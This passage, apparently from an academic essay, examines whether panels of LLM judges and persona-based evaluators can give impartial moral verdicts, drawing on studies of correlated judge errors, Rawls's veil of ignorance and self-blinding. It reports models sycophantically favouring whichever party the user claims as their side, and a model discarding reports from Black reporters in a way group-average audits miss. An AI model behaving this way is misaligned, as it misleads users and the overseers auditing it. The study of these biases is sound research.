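The mean of *n* independent evaluators has an error variance of *V*/*n*. Setting this equal to the variance of the real panel's error and solving for *n* gives the effective number of evaluators:

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys. The effective number of evaluators is *k* when *r* = 0 and one when *r* = 1. If the correlation between evaluators' errors varies from pair to pair, *r* is the mean over all pairs. For any *r* above zero, the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, so a panel with a correlation of 0.4 is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent evaluators, however large it is.

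As a rough example, jury learning's error fell from 0.61 for one annotator to 0.27 for the mean of ten. If these average errors behave like standard deviations, the variance fell to about a fifth. That would make the ten predictions worth about five independent ones, which implies a correlation *r* between their errors of about 0.11. These are errors in predicting what people would say, though, not the people's own biases.

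### Nine models worth two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the task is to choose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli treated the majority human label as correct and any other answer as an error.

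| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of models (out of 9) | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Effective number of human labels (out of 10) | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

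To predict the panel's accuracy, Kohli estimated how often each model made each kind of mistake on easy, medium and hard items, then simulated models that made those mistakes independently. On MNLI, the real panel's accuracy was 22 points below this prediction. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

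The panel was barely better than its best member on MNLI and clearly worse on the other two datasets. But a platform could not use the best model instead, because identifying it requires the correct labels.

Choosing models from different companies did little to make their errors independent. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies, and each of the three most closely correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation on MNLI to 0.456.

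Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the votes alone, and on MNLI it did worse than a plain majority (70.7%). Weighting the judges by their accuracy, which requires correct labels, reached 72.2%. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap on any of these datasets or on a fourth that compared chatbot answers. A third method, which used the correlations to set the weights, closed 21% of the gap on the fourth dataset but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

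For the human comparison, Kohli randomly drew ten of the 100 human labels for each item. These ten were worth between four and six independent labels, roughly twice as many as the nine models' labels were worth. But this comparison favors people, because their own majority defines the correct answer. If most of the 100 people misread a sentence in the same way, the method counts them as right and misses their shared error.

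### More judges and newer ones

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) put 32 models on a panel for the same three kinds of task. By Kohli's method, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes, so more than tripling the number of models had not increased the number of independent votes.

The effective number also depends on what the panel is for. The 32 models estimated what share of people would give each answer, as distributional pluralism requires, about as well as a random sample of 2.3 to 3.8 people. Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would do no better than about four people. They also tested a different panel on 1,000 comments labelled for toxicity, and its departures from human opinion were about as varied as those of 2.8 people drawn at random.

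More accurate models may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten much less accurate judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adjusting for how hard the items were for the small models hardly changed the correlation between the leading models' errors.

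An average correlation can also hide the most dangerous pattern, in which errors are concentrated in one group of judges. Hossain and colleagues found that in this case the measured correlation can fall while the majority's verdicts become less reliable. For example, if a block of evaluators on a panel shares a prejudice about travellers, the average correlation over all pairs might still be reassuringly low.

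### Personas on one model

Simulated evaluators often run on a single model, which probably makes them share more errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a 2026 audit of model judges, the correlation between judges' errors in single-model panels was 0.94 to 0.97 when the model was Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 when it was MiniMax. Even at 0.66, nine judges would be only as informative as about 1.4 independent ones. Personas could lower these correlations if they made the model err in different ways.

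Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, measured shared errors when GPT-5.5 Chat played a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert judging whether evidence supported a claim. Across six datasets, errors correlated at 0.86 between the advocate and the expert, 0.65 between the skeptic and the expert, and 0.52 between the skeptic and the advocate. Together the three were equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges. The skeptic contributed much more on some datasets than on others, since its correlation with the advocate ranged from 0.29 to 0.98. The roles also read each other's arguments, which may have made their errors more alike. Rewriting their prompts helped only a little, and all eight versions that Ji tried failed on the same 49 of 120 test claims.

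A larger and more varied panel did somewhat better. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) wrote 31 personas, from a postcolonial critic to a taxi driver, and asked each which of two stories was more like a third. On Qwen3, one persona was right 69.1% of the time on average, and the majority of all 31 was right 74.3% of the time. If the 31 voters had been independent, with the same average accuracy, their majority would have been right about 99% of the time. Personas with an explicit method of interpretation were slightly less accurate individually than the everyday characters, but their errors were less correlated (0.388 compared with 0.461) and they gained more from voting.

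Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, gave 32 personas detailed personalities and had each one talk to a chatbot before scoring it. Lasting differences between the personas accounted for 1% or less of the variation in scores. The mean of the 32 scores was very reliable (0.93, where 1 is perfect), but so was the mean score from 32 copies of the model with no persona. The reliability evidently came from averaging over many conversations and didn't require different outlooks. Jung and Na warn that this measure would not reveal biases from the shared model, since they move every score the same way.

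None of these experiments had personas from different social groups judge contested comments, so the correlation for that task could be higher or lower. Persona collapse is a reason to expect a high correlation.

### When another judge helps

In 2024, Verga and colleagues reported that panels of small, varied models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Kohli sees no contradiction, because that study compared panels with the average judge, and averaging removes the quirks that worsen the average judge's performance.

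Beating a panel's best judge is harder, and the evidence is mixed. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, cites a study in which three pooled models agreed with expert marks more closely than the best of them did alone. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three or four judges was not reliably better than the most accurate single judge on any of seven panels.

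A weak judge can improve a panel if it is wrong about different items from the others. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. The majority vote's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, even though the removed models had ranked between 1st and 6th and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. The gain came from removing strong models that largely duplicated each other. The search relied on the correct labels, so a developer without them might not find such panels.

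A panel whose errors are more independent isn't necessarily more accurate, since a judge that answers at random also makes independent errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8 because the two groups shared few errors. On general chatbot answers, this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel was more accurate than those three, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

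A developer can also decide case by case which judges to consult. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, use a small set of labelled examples to sort judges by what they add to the existing panel. They drop a "copy", which adds nothing. A "complement" helps generally, and a "specialist" helps only with certain items. On LLMBar, a test of whether judges can tell which answer follows an instruction, the best single judge was right 68.2% of the time and a panel of all seven was right 66.9% of the time. Using this method to choose judges for each item raised accuracy to 73.3%, with an average of 3.5 judges consulted. On difficult mathematics the full panel did best, and on a large set of human preferences between chatbots the method kept one judge.

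Larger panels also make it harder to learn what a pattern of votes means. Seven judges who answer yes or no can produce 128 patterns, and a developer needs human labels to learn which answer each pattern indicates. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), by the same three researchers, compared a table of every pattern with simpler methods, such as a weighted average. The simpler methods had a lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was clear in 11 of those. The table did better on artificial data in which the right answer depended on a particular combination of six judges, once there were enough labels to fill it.

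### Errors without an answer key

All these studies need an answer key to identify errors. Kohli counts a judgment as an error when it differs from what most of 100 people said about a pair of sentences. A panel that judges whether a joke wrongs somebody has no comparable key, and a correlation between evaluators' errors on language tasks may not carry over to moral ones.

The ratings alone aren't enough to determine the impartial rating. Each rating is *v* + *c* + *e*_i, so raising the impartial rating *v* by 1 and lowering the shared error *c* by 1 leaves every rating unchanged. If every evaluator rates a joke 0, they may share a prejudice, or they may all have correctly recognized that the joke is harmless.

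When a human majority's labels serve as the answer key, an evaluator's insight can be scored as error. Suppose a developer treats the majority label among a town's residents as correct and tests three travellers. All three agree with the residents about ordinary comments and disagree with them about every comment that insults travellers. Their errors have a correlation of 1, so under the formula they count as a single evaluator, who is scored as wrong on every one of those insults.

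Something similar may have happened in the story experiment. The feminist literary critic was the least accurate persona, at 63.6%, and across all personas, responses that used the phrase "gender roles" were right only 42.0% of the time. Upravitelev and colleagues offer two explanations, and the accuracy figures fit both. Attention to gender may not have helped predict which stories people found similar, or the personas' readings may have been valid but missing from the labels.

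### Cancellation as a premise

Averaging works well against the partiality that Hume started from. When parents favour their own children, or moderators go easy on their own friends, each person's bias favours different people. Averaging over a few dozen people with different friends would cancel most of these biases. This part of the cancellation premise is plausible, provided the simulation preserves the differences between people.

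The premise fails for partialities that people learn from a common culture or that simulated evaluators get from a common model. The second problem is easier to reduce. A developer can use several models, give each evaluator a real person's earlier labels, and drop evaluators that duplicate others. But the labels may still reflect the culture's prejudices, and the measurements so far suggest that even models from different companies have a large shared error.

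Adding outsiders, like the people from the distant town, can make the ratings diverge. But the ratings alone don't show which side is mistaken, or whether the two cultures simply value different things.

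## Correcting partiality within each evaluator

Hume's judge corrects a judgment for partiality before stating it. A panel combines its evaluators' judgments without this correction, and averaging them gives the same result only when the evaluators' partialities happen to cancel out.

### A ruined pan

Ana left a pan to soak overnight, and her roommate Ben scrubbed it with steel wool. A new pan costs $100. When asked how much Ana should pay, Ana says $10 and Ben says $90. The average is $50.

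Suppose Ana and Ben each judged the same events as a dispute between "Person D" and "Person Q" instead, without knowing which one they were. Ana now says that the person who soaked the pan should pay $25, and Ben says $35. The average is $30.

The two averages differ because Ben is more partial than Ana. Her stake lowered her answer by $15, while his stake raised his by $55. If his stake had added only $15, the average of their partisan answers would also have been $30. Averaging partisan answers therefore favours the more partial party. It also favours the party with more supporters. If three of Ben's friends join the panel and repeat his $90, the mean rises to $74. If everyone instead judges without knowing whose dispute it is, and the friends say $35 as Ben does, the mean is $33.

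Ana and Ben still differ by $10 after the correction, perhaps because they have different ideas of what roommates owe each other. The correction also does not remove any prejudice they share. If both think that people who soak pans are lazy, they will still think so when they don't know who soaked this pan.

### Rawls's veil of ignorance

John Rawls used a similar correction to choose principles of justice. He imagined people choosing the rules for their society's basic institutions from behind a "veil of ignorance". As W. Russell Neuman of New York University explains in *Justice After Identity* (2026), they know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, race, gender, talents, generation, religion or idea of a good life. They therefore can't design rules to suit themselves. Any of them might turn out to be poor, so caution gives even selfish people a reason to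 think about the poor, whereas Hume's judge needs sympathy to do so.

People who don't know their own identity can still choose different principles. Rawls thought they would pick equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would allow economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst off. Harsanyi's chooser picks the highest average utility. Language models divide in a similar way. *Fairness Behind the Veil* (Dong, Ma et al., 2025) gave four open models surveys based on Rawls's thought experiment, covering income distribution, social mobility and migration. Some, such as phi4, leaned towards equality, while others, such as gemma3, favoured a higher total or more risk.

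Rawls offered the veil of ignorance as a way to test principles and didn't expect anyone to forget who they are. But people are bad at reasoning as if they had forgotten. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites research on hindsight bias finding that people misjudge what they would have thought without a piece of information, even when they have an incentive to pretend not to know it. With a language model, a developer can delete the information from the prompt and ask again.

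### Asking a copy that doesn't know

Christian and Mazor tested this in January 2026 with GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both of which newer models have since overtaken. The first task had 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or promote an employee, in which "yes" always helped the person concerned. Each decision came in eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, and in a ninth that mentioned neither. The researchers measured how strongly a model leaned towards "yes" by its log-odds,

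ln(P(yes) / P(no)),

and used the ninth version's answer, the "blinded" answer, as the standard. They then measured how far the other answers were from it:

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| The question of what it would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
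| A version without them, later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 multiplies or divides the odds of a "yes" by about 3.8, and a distance of 3.85 by about 47.

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. But the instructions also reduced the average differences between groups, so they would have seemed partly successful in an audit that compared only group averages. In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favoured men by default, but favoured women when the researchers asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender.

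Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When asked to ignore race and gender, or to estimate their answer without this information, the models used the tool only 8% to 35% of the time. Pronouns revealed the person's gender in 18% to 78% of the prompts sent to the copies. For the main test, the researchers therefore wrote the redacted prompts themselves and showed each model its copy's answer.

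Both models usually adopted that answer. Their decisions were then closer to the blinded ones than with no intervention, and no longer significantly favoured any group. This is good evidence that the models can use a correction somebody else has prepared, but they were much worse at preparing one themselves.

The second task resembles Ana and Ben's quarrel. Each of its 60 disputes included both parties' full accounts, and the user called one account "my side". Switching which side was the user's changed support for a given position by an average of 16.10 log-odds units in Qwen and 9.34 in GPT-4.1, in the user's favour. An instruction not to be sycophantic (not to side with users to please them) hardly helped Qwen and made GPT-4.1 favour the other party by 5.94 units.

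When each model saw how a copy of itself had judged the same dispute, presented as one between two strangers labelled with letters, its bias became much smaller but didn't disappear. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor infer that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. But GPT-4.1 might have treated the copy's verdict as one more piece of evidence and weighed it with the same bias as before.

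The study defines the blinded answer as the standard, so its results can't show that this answer is impartial. The copy is the same model, so it keeps any prejudice that doesn't depend on the deleted facts. A developer must also decide which facts to delete. If the writer's identity is deleted, for example, the copy can't distinguish a comment that reclaims a slur from a hateful one. Christian and Mazor accept that fairness sometimes requires knowing such facts.

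### Ignoring identity and ignoring people

A model can also avoid judging people by their race by disregarding what they say, as Arnold, Calvo and colleagues found using a guessing game in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (October 2026).

The game has two urns, one mostly full of red chips and the other of blue. The model must work out which urn the chips are coming from. It sees one chip, and then a "reporter" announces the colour of another. Reporters tell the truth 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know this and has to estimate their reliability, *q*, between 0 and 1. If a share *p* of the chips in each urn have its main colour, a report of "red" should multiply the odds of the red urn by

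((1 − *p*) + *q*(2*p* − 1)) / (*p* − *q*(2*p* − 1)).

When *p* and *q* are both 0.8, the ratio is 0.68 / 0.32, or about 2.1, which would raise an even chance to 68%. When *q* is 0.5, the ratio is exactly 1, so if a model answers 0.5, the report doesn't change the estimate.

The researchers ran 6,600 sessions on ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models and varied how the prompt described the reporter. The widest racial gap came from a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at high reasoning effort. It discarded 46% of reports from reporters described as Black and 9% from those described as white. Among the reporters it assessed, it rated Black reporters slightly more reliable (0.85 compared with 0.81). But across all sessions, its average reliability estimate was 0.69 for Black reporters and 0.78 for white reporters. An audit that left out the discarded reports would have found a small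 bias in favour of Black reporters.

Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report, and a larger OpenAI model discarded reports from white reporters more often. The reporters were only descriptions in a prompt. Arnold and colleagues attribute the effect to safety training but did not compare the models with versions that lacked it.

Instructions again made things worse. When told to treat the description of the reporter as irrelevant, Luna at low effort discarded between 63% and 93% of reports from each group, including reporters with no description. Deleting the description might work better. In one comparison, a model discarded 77% of reports when the reporter was described as a Black elementary-school boy, 17% when the boy was white, and 13% when there was no description.

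Feedback was the remedy that worked. In another version of the game, a program scored the model's estimates over twelve rounds and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black and white reporters was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested. When the program scored the estimates but did not reveal whether the reports were true, most models discarded more reports.

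A platform that judges contested comments has no known truth to check its verdicts against. If a model judge discards a traveller's account of sleeping in barns because a traveller wrote it, the panel loses the standpoint its designer wanted to add, and nobody could tell from the verdict.

### A view from everywhere

Neuman suggests that a language model might become impartial by accumulating identities, whereas Rawls removes them from the judge. The model has learned from writing by and about rich and poor people, conservatives and progressives, but has no class, race or childhood of its own. Without an assigned persona, it might therefore combine many standpoints in its judgments, giving what he calls a "view from everywhere". He presents this as a hypothesis and says that models are not "disinterested sages".

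The idea has a precedent in Tomczak (2023), *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, which proposes using AI as an external version of Smith's spectator because it can learn from more varied circumstances than any one person encounters. The paper reports no experiment, and Tomczak had serious doubts about the proposal. A model that knew only its users' society could reflect and strengthen their prejudices, and true sympathy would require it to understand emotions. He wanted people to use such a spectator as a second opinion and remain responsible for their decisions.

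Neuman lists four mechanisms that could make a model's answers look impartial:

- Rawlsian abstraction: the model disregards who people are, protects basic liberties and gives special weight to the worst off.
- Corpus averaging: it produces a statistical compromise between the positions in its training text.
- Dominant discourse: it repeats the norms of educated, English-language, professional institutions.
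- Alignment-induced universalism: its later training rewarded talk of safety, fairness and inclusion.

A model could recommend helping the poor for any of these reasons, in much the same words. To tell the reasons apart, Neuman proposes asking the model to judge with no assigned identity, then as a particular kind of person, and then without knowing which person in the society it will be. Some societies would consist of invented groups, such as Orins and Taves, so the model couldn't rely on what people usually say about familiar ones. Others would reverse familiar roles, making a historically dominant group the worst off. Researchers would put the same dilemmas to people, and to models before and after the training that turns them into assistants.

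Suppose a society is 90% Orins and 10% Taves, and the Taves are already worse off. A policy would give each Orin 1 unit of income and take 5 from each Tave. Someone with an equal chance of being any person in this society would expect to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 units, so a chooser who maximises expected income accepts the policy, while one who puts the worst off first rejects it. If a model accepts the policy for Orins and Taves but rejects it when the Taves are given the name of a familiar minority, it is responding to the name.

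Neuman's abstract refers to data comparing people with models before and after this training, but the draft contains no results. The nearest data are in an earlier paper by his group, *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025), which gave twelve political scales to Llama 3.1 8B before and after assistant training. After training, its answers were more liberal by an average of 11% of each scale's range.

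Two of the twelve scales account for slightly more than all of that shift. Answers moved by 95% of the range on a sexism scale and 43% on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism. Across the other ten, the average change was about 1% in the conservative direction. The untrained model strongly agreed with every sexism-scale statement that the paper describes, which could reflect a general tendency to agree as much as an opinion about sexism.

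Neuman and colleagues suggested that models tend to act as an "every-person" who looks for the best outcome for all. Their experiment can't test this, because they didn't vary the model's identity or hide its place in society. A change in the answers after assistant training is weak evidence that trained norms affect them, but it is no evidence of whether the model was integrating standpoints or averaging text before the training.

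Other research doesn't settle the matter either. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models rely on different moral principles from each other and from a nationally representative human sample, and that these differences grow as models become more capable. If models were integrating everyone's standpoint, one might expect the more capable ones to converge. *Triangles, Justice, and AI* (Asghari and Biały) tested something like Neuman's invented societies by having seven models apply the theories of Rawls and the libertarian Robert Nozick to a world of sentient geometric shapes. One model reasoned well, while others gave confused or generic answers. But a model that can apply Rawls's theory on request doesn't necessarily judge that way by default.

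Even Neuman's full design might not identify the mechanism, because a model whose training had rewarded Rawlsian answers could pass all his tests. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, including Neuman, point out that behavioural audits measure what a model says, not the computation that produces it.

There are also reasons to doubt that the view is from everywhere. Neuman notes that wealthy, literate people produce more of the text that models learn from, and that marginalised groups may appear mainly in outsiders' descriptions. The result resembles a panel whose members have weights that nobody chose or can inspect. Models also sometimes judge from a particular position. In the disputes that Christian and Mazor studied, both models tended to take the user's position.

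### Young's objection and a reply

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in 1990 that the ideal of impartiality can suppress differences between social groups and let a dominant group present its own standpoint as universal. Neuman applies this argument to models that consistently appeal to rights, tolerance and harm reduction. Those values may be defensible, but they may also be the professional norms of universities and technology companies. Calling these values unbiased would make one group's morality the standard for judging everyone else's.

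Blindness to identity can have the same effect. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that paying too little attention to identity when interpreting a social situation is itself a substantive stance. A judge who doesn't know how often innkeepers turn travellers away may see "No rooms for travellers" as one businessman's choice of customers, which is also how people who have always found a room see it.

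The best reply is that a judge can set aside which party is her own and still learn everything about what each party goes through. In Christian and Mazor's dispute task, the copy reads both accounts in full, and the only thing it isn't told is which one is the user's. Smith's spectator likewise imagines the sufferer's whole situation. And anyone who complains that a dominant group has passed off its standpoint as universal seems to assume that some other standpoint would be less one-sided.

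This argument defends the ideal of impartiality, but not any particular judge's claim to have reached it. A judge who has never been turned away from an inn may not know what she has overlooked, and a model that has learned about travellers from innkeepers has the same problem. Letting real travellers correct the judge's picture is a better safeguard than more careful reasoning.

### Correcting first, combining second

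A developer could combine the two approaches. The program would give each simulated evaluator both sides' accounts under neutral labels, collect verdicts that don't depend on whose side is whose, and then average them. Suppose that evaluator *i*'s partiality *b*_i consists of a part *s*_i that comes from its stake and a part *u*_i that comes from everything else. If the correction removes *s*_i completely, the panel's mean is

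*v* + Σ *w*_i *u*_i.

In the pan example, correction removes Ben's $55 and Ana's $15, and averaging settles the remaining $10 difference between them. A prejudice that all the evaluators share is part of *u*_i, so neither step removes it.

There appears to be no published test of this method, and it would be hardest to apply where platforms most need it, in disputes about a group the persona belongs to. Neutral labels can hide which roommate is Ana, but in a dispute about travellers they can't hide from a traveller persona which side is its own. If the developer removes the fact that the evaluator is a traveller, the evaluator also loses whatever the persona contributed about travellers' lives, and a panel of personas stripped in this way is one model asked several times.

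In jury learning, by contrast, the developer can't delete only the information about an annotator's stake, because the numbers that represent each annotator combine the effects of their stake, experience and taste.

It would also be hard to tell whether the correction had worked. A corrected evaluator should sometimes disagree with the person it represents, so a mismatch with that person's recorded ratings might mean that the evaluator represents the person poorly or that the correction worked. Jang and colleagues distinguish between testing whether a simulated deliberation resembles how people actually deliberate and testing whether it is balanced, inclusive and responsive to reasons. A corrected panel would need the second kind of test, or a comparison with ratings from people who had judged without knowing which side was theirs.

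A developer could test the correction on Christian and Mazor's 60 disputes by filling most of each panel with one party's supporters. If the correction works, the verdict should hardly move, as when Ben's friends raised the mean from $30 to $33. The average of partisan verdicts should move a lot.

### What could give the verdict authority

According to the authority premise, what remains after combination is what people would approve from a common point of view. There is little reason to believe this of a panel of uncorrected evaluators. The $50 in the pan example depends on how partial Ben happens to be, and neither roommate would have proposed it without knowing which roommate they were.

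Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen raise a related objection about courts, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025). They argue that a judge who uses a language model to find the "ordinary meaning" of a law replaces their own decision about what the law is with the surveyed public's combined opinions, or a model's prediction of them, and brings in the public's biases.

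The premise is more plausible if each evaluator's partiality is corrected before averaging. Someone who cared equally about both roommates could approve of relying on the $30, because neither roommate's stake affected it. Most of the authority then comes from the correction, and averaging only settles a modest difference in values. This works for the roommates because hiding which side an evaluator is on removes most of the partiality. It would not work for the residents, whose partiality towards the innkeeper rests on a false belief about travellers and ignorance of their lives.

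An impartial verdict may also lack the authority to bind anyone. Neuman holds that a model can't make a distribution legitimate by recommending it, and that authority must remain connected to public reasoning, accountable institutions and the participation of the people affected. A platform could therefore have good evidence that its panel's verdict is fair and still owe the innkeeper and the travellers a chance to contest it.
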